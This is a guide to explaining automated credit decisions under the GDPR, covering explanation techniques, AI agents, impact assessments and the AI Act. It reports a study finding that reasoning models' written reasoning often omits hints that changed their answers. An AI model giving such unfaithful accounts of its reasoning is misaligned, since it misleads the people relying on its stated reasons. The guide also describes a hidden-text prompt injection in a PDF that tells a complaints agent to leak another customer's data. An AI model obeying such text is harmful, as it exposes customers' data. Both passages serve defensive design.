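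An authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy that covers the secrets a controller gives them. A company also can't call everything about its model a trade secret. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who took reasonable steps to protect it. A lender's use of income as a factor, for example, meets none of these conditions.

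The judgment leaves unclear whether a lender must go to the authority whenever it withholds something or only when the applicant complains. If a lender gets a hundred requests a month, sending the authority a file for each would be impractical for both. It is better to write explanations that contain no secrets and use the procedure only for the rare applicant who asks for more.

An Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and ordered a credit agency to supply compliant information within four weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

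### Refusals that an officer has reviewed

The right in Article 15(1)(h) clearly covers Article 22 decisions. Like Article 13, it applies "at least" in those cases, so lawyers can argue that it extends further. But an applicant can't be sure of having this right if an officer has properly reviewed the refusal.

Borrowers have a stronger claim under Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive, which also covers decisions a person has made. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), consumers can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) considers the GDPR an important guide to this provision because the wording is so similar. The lender can therefore use one kind of letter for both laws. Article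 86 of the AI Act contains a related right for certain high-risk systems.

### The Dutch draft

The Dutch AP published draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions in April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. According to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP told conference participants that month that the guidance would come out later in the year. The AP does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so controllers should treat the draft as a sign of its thinking.

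The draft distinguishes a general explanation, which a controller gives everyone in advance, from a specific one, which it gives on request. According to Hogan Lovells, the specific explanation covers the person's data that served as factors, the weight of each factor in this decision, intermediate steps such as scores or categories, and the connection between the data and the result. As with notices, the AP recommends starting with a short overview that leads to more detail.

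In the draft, the AP also addresses language, citing an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reproduces a bad explanation in which a company tells an applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The AP's improved version says that the lender refused the loan and that the amount requested had the most influence.

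A controller can limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or prevent people from gaming the system, but a general concern about either is not enough. The controller must tell the person that the explanation is incomplete and why, and that she can complain to the AP and go to court.

In another publication, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens criticises online recruitment tests that give the employer more detailed results than the candidate, who can then hardly defend herself. Likewise, if the lender's officers can see the main reasons for a score, the applicant should be able to see them too.

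### A refusal that anyone can recalculate

Suppose the lender replaced its model with a formula:

Score = 50 + 10 × income − 8 × late payments − 0.5 × debt ratio

Income is monthly, in thousands of euros. Late payments cover the past two years, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income spent on repaying debts. An applicant who chose the instant answer earns €2,200 a month, has paid late twice and spends €880 a month, or 40% of her income, on debts. Her score is 50 + 22 − 16 − 20 = 36, and the lender refuses anyone below 40.

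| If only this had been different | Her score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One late payment instead of two | 50 + 22 − 8 − 20 = 44 | Approved |
| Income of €2,600 instead of €2,200 | 50 + 26 − 16 − 20 = 40 | Approved |
| Debt ratio of 32% instead of 40% | 50 + 22 − 16 − 16 = 40 | Approved |

Each row is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. The income row is correct arithmetic but misleading advice. If she earned more and her repayments stayed at €880, her debt ratio would fall too, so an income of about €2,420 would have been enough. For the debt ratio to reach 32% at her present income, her repayments would have to fall by €176 to €704. The letter should give her these figures:

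A lender could explain a refusal to a loan applicant like this: "We have refused your loan application of 1 December 2026. A computer made this decision, as you agreed when you applied. You scored 36 points, and we lend from 40. We used your income of €2,200 a month (from your bank statements), your repayments of €880 a month on other debts, which are 40% of your income, and your two late payments in the past two years, on 15 January 2025 and 10 June 2026 (both from the credit agency Example Score). We would have approved your application if any one of these things had been different: you had paid late once, not twice; you repaid €704 a month or less on other debts; or you earned €2,420 a month or more and had the same debts. The late payment of January 2025 stops counting on 15 January 2027. If nothing else changes, you will then score 44 and we will approve a new application. We will keep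 to this until 30 June 2027, even if we change our scoring. If something here is wrong, if there is something we should know, or if you simply want a review, you can reply to this letter or call us, and a loan officer who can grant the loan will look at your application again. You do not have to give a reason. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court."

The dates are the most useful part. If she paid on time in January 2025 and the agency made a mistake, she knows at once that the mistake led to the loan refusal. A linked page could show the calculation, since the AP expects a specific explanation to include the weight of each factor.

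The lender couldn't keep a formula this simple secret for long, though it may hesitate to print the weights because competitors could copy them. The formula contains four fixed numbers, and applicants have a right to their own data and scores. Four applicants whose data differed enough could therefore compare their letters and calculate all four numbers.

### Models without a readable formula

The AP calls models like this one insightful because they have few factors, equal changes in the data always have equal effects, and each factor always moves the score in the same direction. Large regression models and decision trees need extra work before people can follow them, and with some neural networks nobody can trace how the data led to the result.

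If the lender's usual model has dozens of interacting factors, the lender needs software to find the reasons for a score. One family of methods, called feature attribution, divides the difference between a person's score and a reference score among the factors. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of joint work.

For example, suppose the average applicant scores 60 and only two facts about the nurse matter: her short credit history and her recent change of address. With only the credit history, the model would give her 50. With only the move, it would give her 55. With both, it gives her 31. The credit history therefore lowers her score by 10 points if the software adds it first and by 24 if it adds it after the move, an average of 17. The move lowers her score by 5 or 19 points, an average of 12. The two averages add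 up to the 29-point difference between her score and the average applicant's.

With n factors, the software would have to do this for every possible order. The share of factor i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

where the sum covers all n! orders, B is the set of factors that come before i in an order, and v is the model's average score when it knows only the factors in the brackets. Twenty factors already produce more than a million different sets, so SHAP usually estimates the result. The model also can't really leave a factor blank. The software fills the gap with other applicants' values, and can create people who don't exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

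LIME, another attribution tool, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, has the model score them and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The weights describe how the model behaves near this applicant and may be wrong for others.

Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised them in a 2018 article. If x is the applicant's data and f the model, the software looks for the data x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is at least 40. It can do this by trying out inputs, without access to the model's inner workings. But someone has to define "closest", which means deciding how many euros of income are equivalent to one late payment. Developers often measure each change against how much applicants normally differ on that factor.

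### How explanations go wrong

A feature attribution approximates the model and can be unfaithful to it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives cases where SHAP scores mislead people about the factors behind a result, and describes how the SHAP tool's estimation makes this worse. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), small changes in the data can also produce quite different explanations. It argues that someone who disputes a SHAP or LIME explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. It also argues that data protection law gives weak protection because it does not require explanations to be faithful.

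That last point is hard to defend after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If a controller has to explain the procedure it "actually applied", giving the wrong factor as the reason breaches the GDPR, even if the software that chose the factor is widely used. The lender can reduce this risk by using counterfactuals and testing each one before sending the letter. It can run the altered data through the model and check that the result is an approval. It can also change an applicant's income by €10 and check whether the main reasons stay the same.

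Correct explanations can still conflict. The applicant with 36 points looks different depending on whom the lender compares her with:

| Compared with | Income | Late payments | Debt ratio | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (income €3,000, 0.5 late payments, ratio 30%, score 61) | −8 | −12 | −5 | −25 |
| An applicant who just got a loan (income €2,400, 1 late payment, ratio 50%, score 41) | −2 | −8 | +5 | −5 |

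Her debts count against her in one comparison and in her favour in the other, and both comparisons are accurate. A lender that can choose between them after the refusal will be tempted to pick the one that is harder to dispute, so it should choose one in advance and name it in the letter.

Counterfactuals give the lender even more choice about what to disclose. With dozens of factors, hundreds of combinations might have led to approval, and the lender can print only a few. If the letter had mentioned only the higher income needed for approval, the applicant would not have learned that a disputed late payment was decisive.

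When a lender gives counterfactuals, it should include those the applicant can't act on, such as being ten years older, because they can provide strong grounds for a complaint. In a Finnish case in the AP's draft, a man whose loan application a computer had rejected asked for an explanation and found that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The lender should at least test its model for such results and fix it before anyone has to ask.

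Applicants can also use explanations to game the system. The applicant in the example could borrow from her brother, pay off one of her loans and bring her recorded repayments down to €704. She would then score 40 without being any more likely to repay. Late payments in an agency's records are much harder to manipulate. The lender can therefore explain most factors openly and say less about those that applicants can manipulate, if it can show that the risk is real.

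### Grounds for contesting a decision

A counterfactual letter mainly helps people get a loan later. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call this recourse in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know how to change her situation, whereas someone contesting it believes it was wrong. They argue that counterfactuals, LIME and similar methods do little to help people contest decisions.

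For example, LIME might show that the model gives an applicant a higher score if she asks for a larger loan. A larger loan is unlikely to make her a better credit risk, so the model probably makes mistakes with people like her. But those mistakes may affect only people with slightly different data, and her own refusal could still be right. In the terms of Freiesleben and colleagues, she has shown that there is an error somewhere nearby, which gives a lender no good reason to reverse her refusal.

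They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- The data are wrong, and the correct data would have led to a different decision. The applicants whose file still shows a debt they have paid off are in this position.
- The lender ignored other information that would have changed the result, such as the nurse's foreign bank statements.
- Other models with equally good support reach a different result for the same person. Suppose the lender could have chosen any of ten equally accurate models, and six of them would have approved the nurse. Her refusal then depends on an arbitrary choice.

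Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU already have legal rights to some of this evidence. This is clearly true for wrong data, since Article 15 gives people a copy of their data and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. A right to the results of rival models is more doubtful, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure the controller applied, and the controller didn't apply the rival models. The lender can still run the comparison itself, which takes little extra work, and refer applicants to an officer when the models give conflicting results.

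*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision, which is a useful standard for a letter. Most of the lender's letter falls short of it. Knowing that an income of €2,420 would have been enough gives the applicant no argument if she really earns €2,200. The listed facts, their sources and the dates of the late payments are more useful to her, because she can contest the decision if any of them are wrong.

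The AP's draft also refers to an interdisciplinary study that found none of the available techniques explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so a controller may have to add information of its own. The AP sees no technique that is good enough yet for opaque models. An organisation that wants to use an opaque model for automated decisions must work out beforehand whether it can meet its duty to explain those decisions at all. If the lender's formula predicts defaults nearly as well as its complex model, this is one more reason to choose the formula.

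The nurse and the applicant with two late payments need different letters. "With three years of credit history in this country, you would have received the loan" may be true, but the nurse would have to wait three years to benefit from it. She would benefit more from knowing that the lender had no information about her years abroad and that an officer will decide again if she sends her foreign bank statements. SHAP and counterfactual software can't produce that explanation, because they only vary the data the model already has. Someone at the lender has to know what is missing and write it into the letter.

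## Applying the rules to generative models and AI agents

The lender can explain a score from a formula by changing one number and recalculating. The output of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is much harder to explain. The model writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. The lender could use a model to read an applicant's file and draft an assessment that ends with "lend" or "refuse". If the lender also connects the model to its mailbox and databases and lets the model choose the steps towards a goal, the lender is running an AI agent.

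The AEPD's guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats an agent as one of the means a controller chooses for processing data, like any other software. The controller's duties stay the same, but several become harder to carry out.

### Reasons written by a model

After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the lender has to explain the procedure it actually applied to the applicant's data. If a generative model drafted the assessment, the lender can name the documents and instructions it gave the model, the version it used and what the officer did with the draft. It can't state how much weight the late payments had, because none of the model's billions of internal numbers stands for late payments.

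A model will always give reasons when asked, but they may leave out something that influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a lender can't tell whether they do from the reasons alone.

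Hints in a loan file, such as the applicant's first name, her street or a clerk's note that she "sounded nervous", could affect the assessment even if the draft mentions only her debt ratio. If the lender copies the draft's reasons into its letter, the applicant may end up disputing a reason that made no difference to the assessment.

The lender can learn more by experiment. Suppose it submits one applicant's file 20 times and the model recommends refusal 14 times. The model recommends refusal only 3 times in 20 when the lender deletes a late payment from the file, and 13 times in 20 when it deletes the clerk's note instead. The late payment clearly matters, although with so few runs the drop of 55 percentage points is uncertain by about 25 points either way. The test gives no sign that the note matters, but 20 runs could easily miss a moderate effect. These results are counterfactual explanations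 that use frequencies instead of points, and the lender can defend them because it has observed them.

In a simpler design, the model extracts the income, debts and dates of late payments from the documents, and a formula calculates the score. An officer can check each extracted fact against the page it came from, and the lender can explain a refusal as it would one based on any other score. But the lender loses the model's ability to handle unusual files, which may be why it wanted a language model.

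### Twenty runs, two answers

A language model can produce different outputs from the same input. If it recommends refusing a loan applicant in 14 of 20 runs on the same file, she has roughly a 30% chance of a recommendation to lend in any one run, and the result varies for reasons unrelated to her. Because outputs can vary in this way, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) call for continuous evaluation. The guidelines interpret the Council's data protection convention, which is not EU law.

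The AEPD attributes this unpredictability to weak control over sources, software versions, memory and the order of tasks, and doesn't consider it inherent in agents. It admits, however, that control is harder in a complex system. One different word, or a delayed reply from another program, can lead an agent to take different steps. The AEPD suggests recording the inputs, the data passed between steps and the settings that control randomness, so that the controller can rerun the decision.

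Being able to replay a decision helps a court or an inspector, but it doesn't make the decision better. If the lender fixes the settings so that this file always leads to refusal, it has only made one of the 20 draws permanent, and reordering the lines of the bank statement might still reverse the result.

A better approach would be to run each file through the system several times and send it to an officer whenever the answers differ. If a file has a 70% chance of refusal on each run, five runs would all give the same answer about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), so an officer would see the file the other 83% of the time.

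### Text in place of a score

When a loan officer disagrees with a score of 31 and approves the loan, the lender records an override. Disagreement with a page of generated prose is harder to count. The officer may change "irregular income" to "seasonal income" and so get the loan approved, or she may rewrite a paragraph because she dislikes its style, and the log shows an edit in both cases. The override rate therefore means little for generated text unless the lender separately counts corrected facts, added facts and reversed recommendations.

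A generative model's poorly founded paragraphs read as smoothly as its well-founded ones. The AEPD describes an "illusion of reliability", in which a system looks consistent and effective even though there is no solid evidence that its results are valid. The AEPD thinks agents' speed and complexity strengthen automation bias.

According to the Council of Europe, a statement that a model invents about an identifiable person can still be personal data. If a lender's AI-generated draft wrongly mentions an applicant's bankruptcy, the lender holds inaccurate data about her. The lender must correct the error in the draft and wherever else the text has gone, and the applicant can ask for a copy of the data.

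Correcting information is feasible as long as it is stored in documents. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), a law firm's summary of a German handout, explains that inside a model the information exists only as statistical patterns, which are difficult to identify, change or remove. The lender should therefore let the model look up the applicant's documents when it needs them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, instead of training it on them. In October 2025 the joint conference of German data protection authorities (DSK) published 18 pages of legal and technical advice on this method, announced in *Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen mit Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025).

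### Actions that don't look like decisions

Now suppose the lender puts an agent in charge of the 2,400 customer complaints it receives each month. The agent takes ten actions per complaint. In seven of them it only reads material such as the message, its attachments, the customer's file and earlier letters. In the other three it assigns a category, changes an entry in the file and sends a reply.

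Sorting complaints doesn't look like making decisions about people, and many agents do fall outside Article 22. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that searches the internet for events and sends employees summaries that match their declared interests. But the category an agent assigns to a complaint can have serious effects. If 200 complaints come from refused loan applicants who want a person to reconsider their applications, and the agent files ten of them under "general dissatisfaction" and replies with a friendly apology, those ten people lose their right to human intervention, although nobody at the lender chose to deny it.

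In SCHUFA, the CJEU refused to let companies avoid Article 22 by separating a calculation from the final act. The same reasoning suggests judging an agent's steps together, by their final effect on the person. The CJEU has not yet decided such a case, so the lender should check, for each category, whether any customer loses something by being placed in it.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. In the AEPD's example, an agent sends a badly written query to a database, receives incomplete data, treats the data as complete and so carries out the wrong tasks. If each of the ten actions is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right for about 90% of the complaints (0.99¹⁰). The other 230 complaints a month contain at least one wrong step.

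### Limits on data and tools

The AEPD distinguishes four degrees of autonomy for AI agents, from proposing actions that a person carries out to acting while a person watches. The controller must choose a degree for each use, and justify and document the choice.

The lender should first limit what the agent can do, because technical limits work even when nobody is paying attention. The AEPD recommends listing the services an agent may use and giving it only the access rights its task needs. In one of its examples, a company that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. Similarly, the complaints agent needs only the file of the customer who wrote and should not search the others.

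The Council of Europe revised its draft in August. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reports that this version would have controllers separate permission to read data from permission to change, send or delete it. Under the draft, controllers should also be able to revoke an agent's credentials without delay.

The AEPD borrows its minimum standard, the "Rule of 2", from computer security. An agent may process content that the organisation doesn't control, access sensitive information, or act without human supervision, but it should never do all three. The complaints agent does all three, because anyone can write to it, it reads financial files and it sends replies without supervision. A fraudster could attach a PDF with white text on a white background that instructs the model to include another customer's data in its answer.

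The lender can solve this by splitting the agent in two. The first part answers general complaints, such as those about a slow app or a long wait on the phone, by choosing from a set of fixed replies, and it can't open any files. The second part reads files and drafts replies, but a person must approve each case before the agent changes or sends anything. An ordinary database search, with no language model, sends every message from a recently refused applicant to the second part, so the ten mislabelled requests would now reach a person. Suppose the second part handles 600 of the 2,400 complaints.

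### Where approval becomes routine

One employee supervises the agent for six hours a day, 20 days a month, which works out to 20 complaints an hour. The time she has for each approval depends on what the lender asks her to approve.

| The employee approves | Approvals an hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 | 18 seconds |
| Every category, change and message | 60 | 1 minute |
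| Each complaint once, as a whole | 20 | 3 minutes |
| Only complaints that need the customer's file | 5 | 12 minutes |

Suppose she needs ten minutes to check a drafted reply against the complaint and the file. If she approves more than six cases an hour, she has to skip part of that check. Checking all 20 properly would take 200 minutes of work every hour, so the lender would need four employees.

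Requiring approval for every action is the weakest scheme, although it looks like the strictest. Of the 200 requests an hour, 140 are only to read something, and about two of the 200 are wrong. After a morning of this, the employee expects to approve every request, and a wrong one looks like all the others. The lender would also log 24,000 human approvals a month, which could mislead its own managers more than anyone else about how much oversight there is.

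At five approvals an hour, the ten-minute checks take 50 minutes. In the remaining ten minutes she can review five of the fixed replies, at two minutes each, which covers a third of them over the month. If the agent picks the wrong reply in 1% of these cases, or 18 a month, she will find about six. By then the customer will already have the wrong answer. That is acceptable for a complaint about the app but would not be for a refused claim.

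The AEPD wants human approval for high-impact actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and suggests letting users add limits, such as a maximum purchase amount. It counts sending a message as irreversible. On a strict reading, a person would have to approve all 20 replies an hour, including the fixed ones. The lender can argue that a fixed reply reveals nothing about the customer and that a second message can correct any mistake, but it should write this reasoning down before it starts.

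Whatever the oversight scheme, the AEPD shares the concern of respondents to the Dutch consultation that the person supervising the system may be blamed for faults in its design. For example, an employee who approves replies at 18 seconds each might be blamed for letting a bad one through.

### Logs, memory and the stop function

Logs let the lender reconstruct what an agent did, but they also gather personal data about customers and staff in one place. If the same model serves several departments, its logs may cover the same person's loan, complaint and job application. The AEPD regards such logs as a safeguard that can turn into excessive surveillance. The lender can't leave out the intermediate steps, either, because according to Rijo, the August draft points out that an agent may process personal data in them even if none appear in the first input or the final output.

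Memory raises a similar problem, because an agent that remembers past complaints may write better replies but seldom needs to know who made them. If it stores the names, a customer might extract them with a series of harmless-looking questions. People's rights to access, correction and erasure also cover the agent's memory, and the AEPD expects the system to support these rights from the design stage.

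A stop function can't depend only on a person noticing a problem, because an agent may do a lot of damage in a minute. The AEPD describes automatic "circuit breakers" that interrupt an agent when it gets stuck in a loop or accesses data on a large scale, and a fixed limit on the number of steps. The complaints agent normally takes ten actions, so the lender could stop it at 25, or as soon as it tries to open a second customer's file for one complaint. Stopping can leave work half done, for example when the agent has changed an entry in the file but not replied to the customer. The lender therefore needs a list of unfinished cases and a way to undo the changes.

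### Who is the controller

To decide who is a controller and who is a processor, the AEPD asks what each party's role would be if the organisation did the same work without an agent. The lender remains the controller. A company that receives customers' data to run the language model for the lender is a processor, and so is one that supplies the whole agent as a service. An insurer that receives a claim from the agent is a controller in its own right, as it would be if a clerk had sent the claim. If using the agent adds recipients that the lender's privacy notice doesn't cover, the lender has to inform people about them.

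The comparison with a clerk works less well when the agent chooses whom to contact. The AEPD mentions that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf, perhaps just to access a news site. It asks controllers not to let agents consent without some form of control. A model provider may also want to use the data for its own purposes, such as retraining. The AEPD accepts that this could be lawful but expects the controller to check the contract and terms of service for such uses.

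Other authorities seem less sure that the roles are easy to identify. In May the Council of Europe warned that it may be hard to determine who is controller, joint controller or processor when an agent connects many services. The August version, as Rijo quotes it, states that calling a system an agent should not "displace nor dilute or alter" these roles. The two statements are compatible, since a role can be clear in law and still hard to establish in a particular system.

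The French CNIL and the country's advisory council on AI published a joint note on agents in July 2026. Its title, given in Martin, Coulouvrat and Helloco's *La CNIL et le Conseil de l’IA et du numérique*, calls the subject an equation with several unknowns for users. The note concerns how agents affect the application of the GDPR, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission for Information Technology and Civil Liberties and Council for AI*. A Digital Policy Alert newsletter adds that persistent memory and outside data sources may affect purpose limitation, data minimisation, transparency and storage limitation. The AEPD sees many of the same risks but attributes them to how organisations configure their agents.

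Much of the remaining guidance has a different focus or carries less weight. The German authorities' *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024) concentrates on the kind of language models used as chatbots. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) is for AI developers. In August, the CNIL followed its July note with an article on agents and GDPR compliance, which TrustArc (2026) lists as non-binding. The EDPB published a report on the privacy risks of language models in April 2025, but an external expert prepared it, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft Guidelines on personal data in blockchain* (2025) notes, so it does not commit the Board. The EDPS's advice on generative AI, revised in October 2025, is only for EU institutions.

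The Council of Europe's committee planned to adopt its guidelines at its November 2026 plenary. The guidelines add no obligations to the existing convention, according to their own text. The AEPD's guide sets no minimum time per case for approvals, and neither does the Dutch advice on human review.

According to Rijo, the August draft also recommends an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow in an agent system. The lender could add a column for each company's role. If it can't fill in the role for a service, it should disconnect that service until it can.

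## Doing the impact assessment and meeting the AI Act's duties

The lender must finish its data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR before the model scores its first application. It already has much of the content, such as the legal grounds, the officers' test results and the draft notice. The AI Act adds further duties, most of which start in December 2027.

### When an assessment is compulsory

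A controller must do an impact assessment whenever its processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 specifically requires one for systematic evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National authorities publish lists of further cases. For other processing, the Article 29 Working Party set out nine signs of high risk in 2017 and thought that any two would call for an assessment in most cases.

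The lender shows at least five of the signs, because it scores people, approves loans automatically, works on a large scale, combines bank statements with agency data and can keep people from getting a contract. A recruitment agency that ranks 300 candidates a year is a less obvious case, but it shows two signs, because ranking is a form of scoring and job-seekers can rarely object to what an agency does with their data. A controller that decides against an assessment should record its reasons.

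### The steps

In March 2026 the Board adopted a draft form for these assessments, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), and took comments until 9 June. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. National authorities will then adopt the form as their only template or make their own compatible with it, according to the EDPB. The law firm Matheson expects that it may become mandatory. In its explanatory notes, the EDPB (2026) leaves the method of analysing risks to the controller. The work follows roughly this order:

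1. Describe the processing, including whose data the lender uses, for what purposes, with which software and suppliers, and for how long.
2. Check the legal ground for each purpose and the need for each item of data, and list the measures that support each GDPR principle and each right of the people affected.
3. Compare the plan with less intrusive alternatives. The lender would have to explain here why it needs a model with dozens of factors if a formula with three predicts defaults nearly as well.
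4. List the risks to applicants, and rate how likely and how severe each one is.
5. Add measures where a risk is too high, and rate it again.
6. Get the advice of the data protection officer, if there is one, and where appropriate the views of the people affected. The lender could ask a consumer organisation and some applicants it refused last year.
7. Decide whether to go ahead.

Human oversight belongs mainly in the template's row on Article 22. The lender lists its measures there, discusses whether they are effective, and marks each one as planned, partially implemented or implemented. "Loan officers review every refusal" describes a measure but not its effectiveness. To discuss effectiveness, the lender needs to know how often its officers catch errors, and a controller that has never tested its reviewers cannot say. The template has separate rows for the notice and for the right of access,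 which includes explanations.

The template also separates the risks of normal operation from those of malfunctions and security breaches. Controllers used to worrying about hackers may neglect the risks of normal operation. The nurse's refusal falls under normal operation, because nobody stole or altered her data and the model worked as its developers had built it.

### Three rows for the lender

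The lender first has to define a high risk. Suppose it counts a risk as high when someone in a recognisable group has more than a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly losing a loan or the opportunity to contest a refusal. Suppose also that 200 of the 3,000 monthly refusals concern people who recently lived abroad, and that 100 of those 200 are mistaken, out of 150 mistaken refusals in total. In the planted-error test, the officers caught 4 of 30 mistakes about people who had recently lived abroad and 20 of 30 other mistakes.

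| Risk to applicants | Before measures | Measures in force | Remaining risk | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer confirms a mistaken refusal | 100 of the 200 people from abroad (50%); 50 of the other 2,800 (2%) | Twelve minutes a case, score hidden at first, power to grant the loan | 87 of the 200 (43%), high; 17 of the 2,800 (under 1%), low | Send people from abroad to an officer without scoring them |
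| An applicant doesn't know that she can ask for a review | 31 of 50 test readers (62%) of a long notice | Short notice above the form; link and phone number in the refusal letter | 4 of 50 test readers (8%), medium | Test more readers |
| The letter gives a reason that was not the officer's | 12 of 50 letters (24%) that software wrote from the score alone | The officer's note supplies the reasons; a colleague compares 50 letters a month with the notes | 1 of 50 letters (2%), low | Send a corrected letter |

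The first row shows how an average can mislead. Over all 3,000 refusals, 104 mistakes (3.5%) would remain, and a lender that looked only at this figure would start at once. But for people from abroad, the risk is more than ten times as high.

The remedy for them is still only a plan, so it doesn't lower the risk yet. Suppose the lender then tests it with 60 invented applicants from abroad who deserve a loan, and the officers refuse 6 of them. That suggests about 10 mistakes a month among the 200 people, or 5%, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 20 mistakes. The upper end is only just within the lender's limit. In the second row, the interval for 4 of 50 readers runs from 3% to 19%, so the lender should ask more people before relying on "medium".

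Many organisations score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. If each is rated from 1 to 4, a rare disaster (1 × 4) gets the same score as an occasional inconvenience (2 × 2). The EDPB warns in a footnote to its template that a risk with very severe consequences may be unacceptable however unlikely it is.

The template ends with four possible decisions: reject the project, consult the authority, approve the project, or approve it on conditions. The lender should choose conditional approval. The model may start once people from abroad go straight to an officer and the trial has shown that this works.

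### Consulting the authority and keeping the assessment current

If the remaining risk is still high and the controller still wants to go ahead, it must consult its supervisory authority before it starts. Recital 84 limits consultation to high risks that the controller cannot reduce, and the template follows the recital. Article 36 itself is badly worded. Read literally, it covers any processing that would pose a high risk without the controller's measures, which is nearly every project that needs an assessment. National law may require more from public authorities.

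The authority has eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If it thinks the planned processing would breach the GDPR, it gives written advice and may use its other powers, including the power to ban the processing. A missing reply does not count as approval, so the authority can still object later.

A three-month delay gives a controller an incentive to call its remaining risk "medium", so the lender should set its risk limits before it sees any test results. It can also avoid the delay honestly by excluding applicants the model assesses badly from the launch.

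A controller must review the assessment when the risk changes. For the lender, a new model version, a new use for the score, a fall in the officers' detection rate or a run of similar complaints could each prompt a review. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025, includes a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) summarises the lesson as keeping risk assessments up to date and monitoring the product after launch.

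### What the AI Act adds

*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. The Act therefore divides duties between the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or uses it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The lender trains its own model, so it is both. If it bought a finished scoring system, it would normally be only the deployer.

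The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, access to public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. A scoring formula whose numbers people set by hand probably falls outside the Act, though the GDPR still applies.

The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's legislators postponed them because the standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The law firm Steptoe points out that duties the Omnibus does not mention keep their old dates.

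| AI Act | Who owes it | From when | What it adds to the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) | The system must let people understand its limits, notice automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| Article 26, duties of users | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same dates | Follow the instructions; give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support; keep logs for at least six months; for listed uses, tell people that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them |
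| Article 27, fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that assess credit or price life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 | Assess the effects on all fundamental rights before first use and send the result to the authority that supervises the AI Act |
| Article 50, disclosure | Providers of chatbots and of systems that generate content; deployers of deepfakes, emotion recognition and some published texts | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on the market | Tell people they are dealing with AI, and mark or label artificial content, even if the system is not high-risk |
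| Article 86, explanation | Deployer of a system for a listed use | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but see below | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects someone, if no other EU law gives that right |

It is unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. The article is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so on its wording it has applied since August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so a deployer could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before then. The question matters less for a refused borrower, because the consumer credit directive already gives her a right to an explanation.

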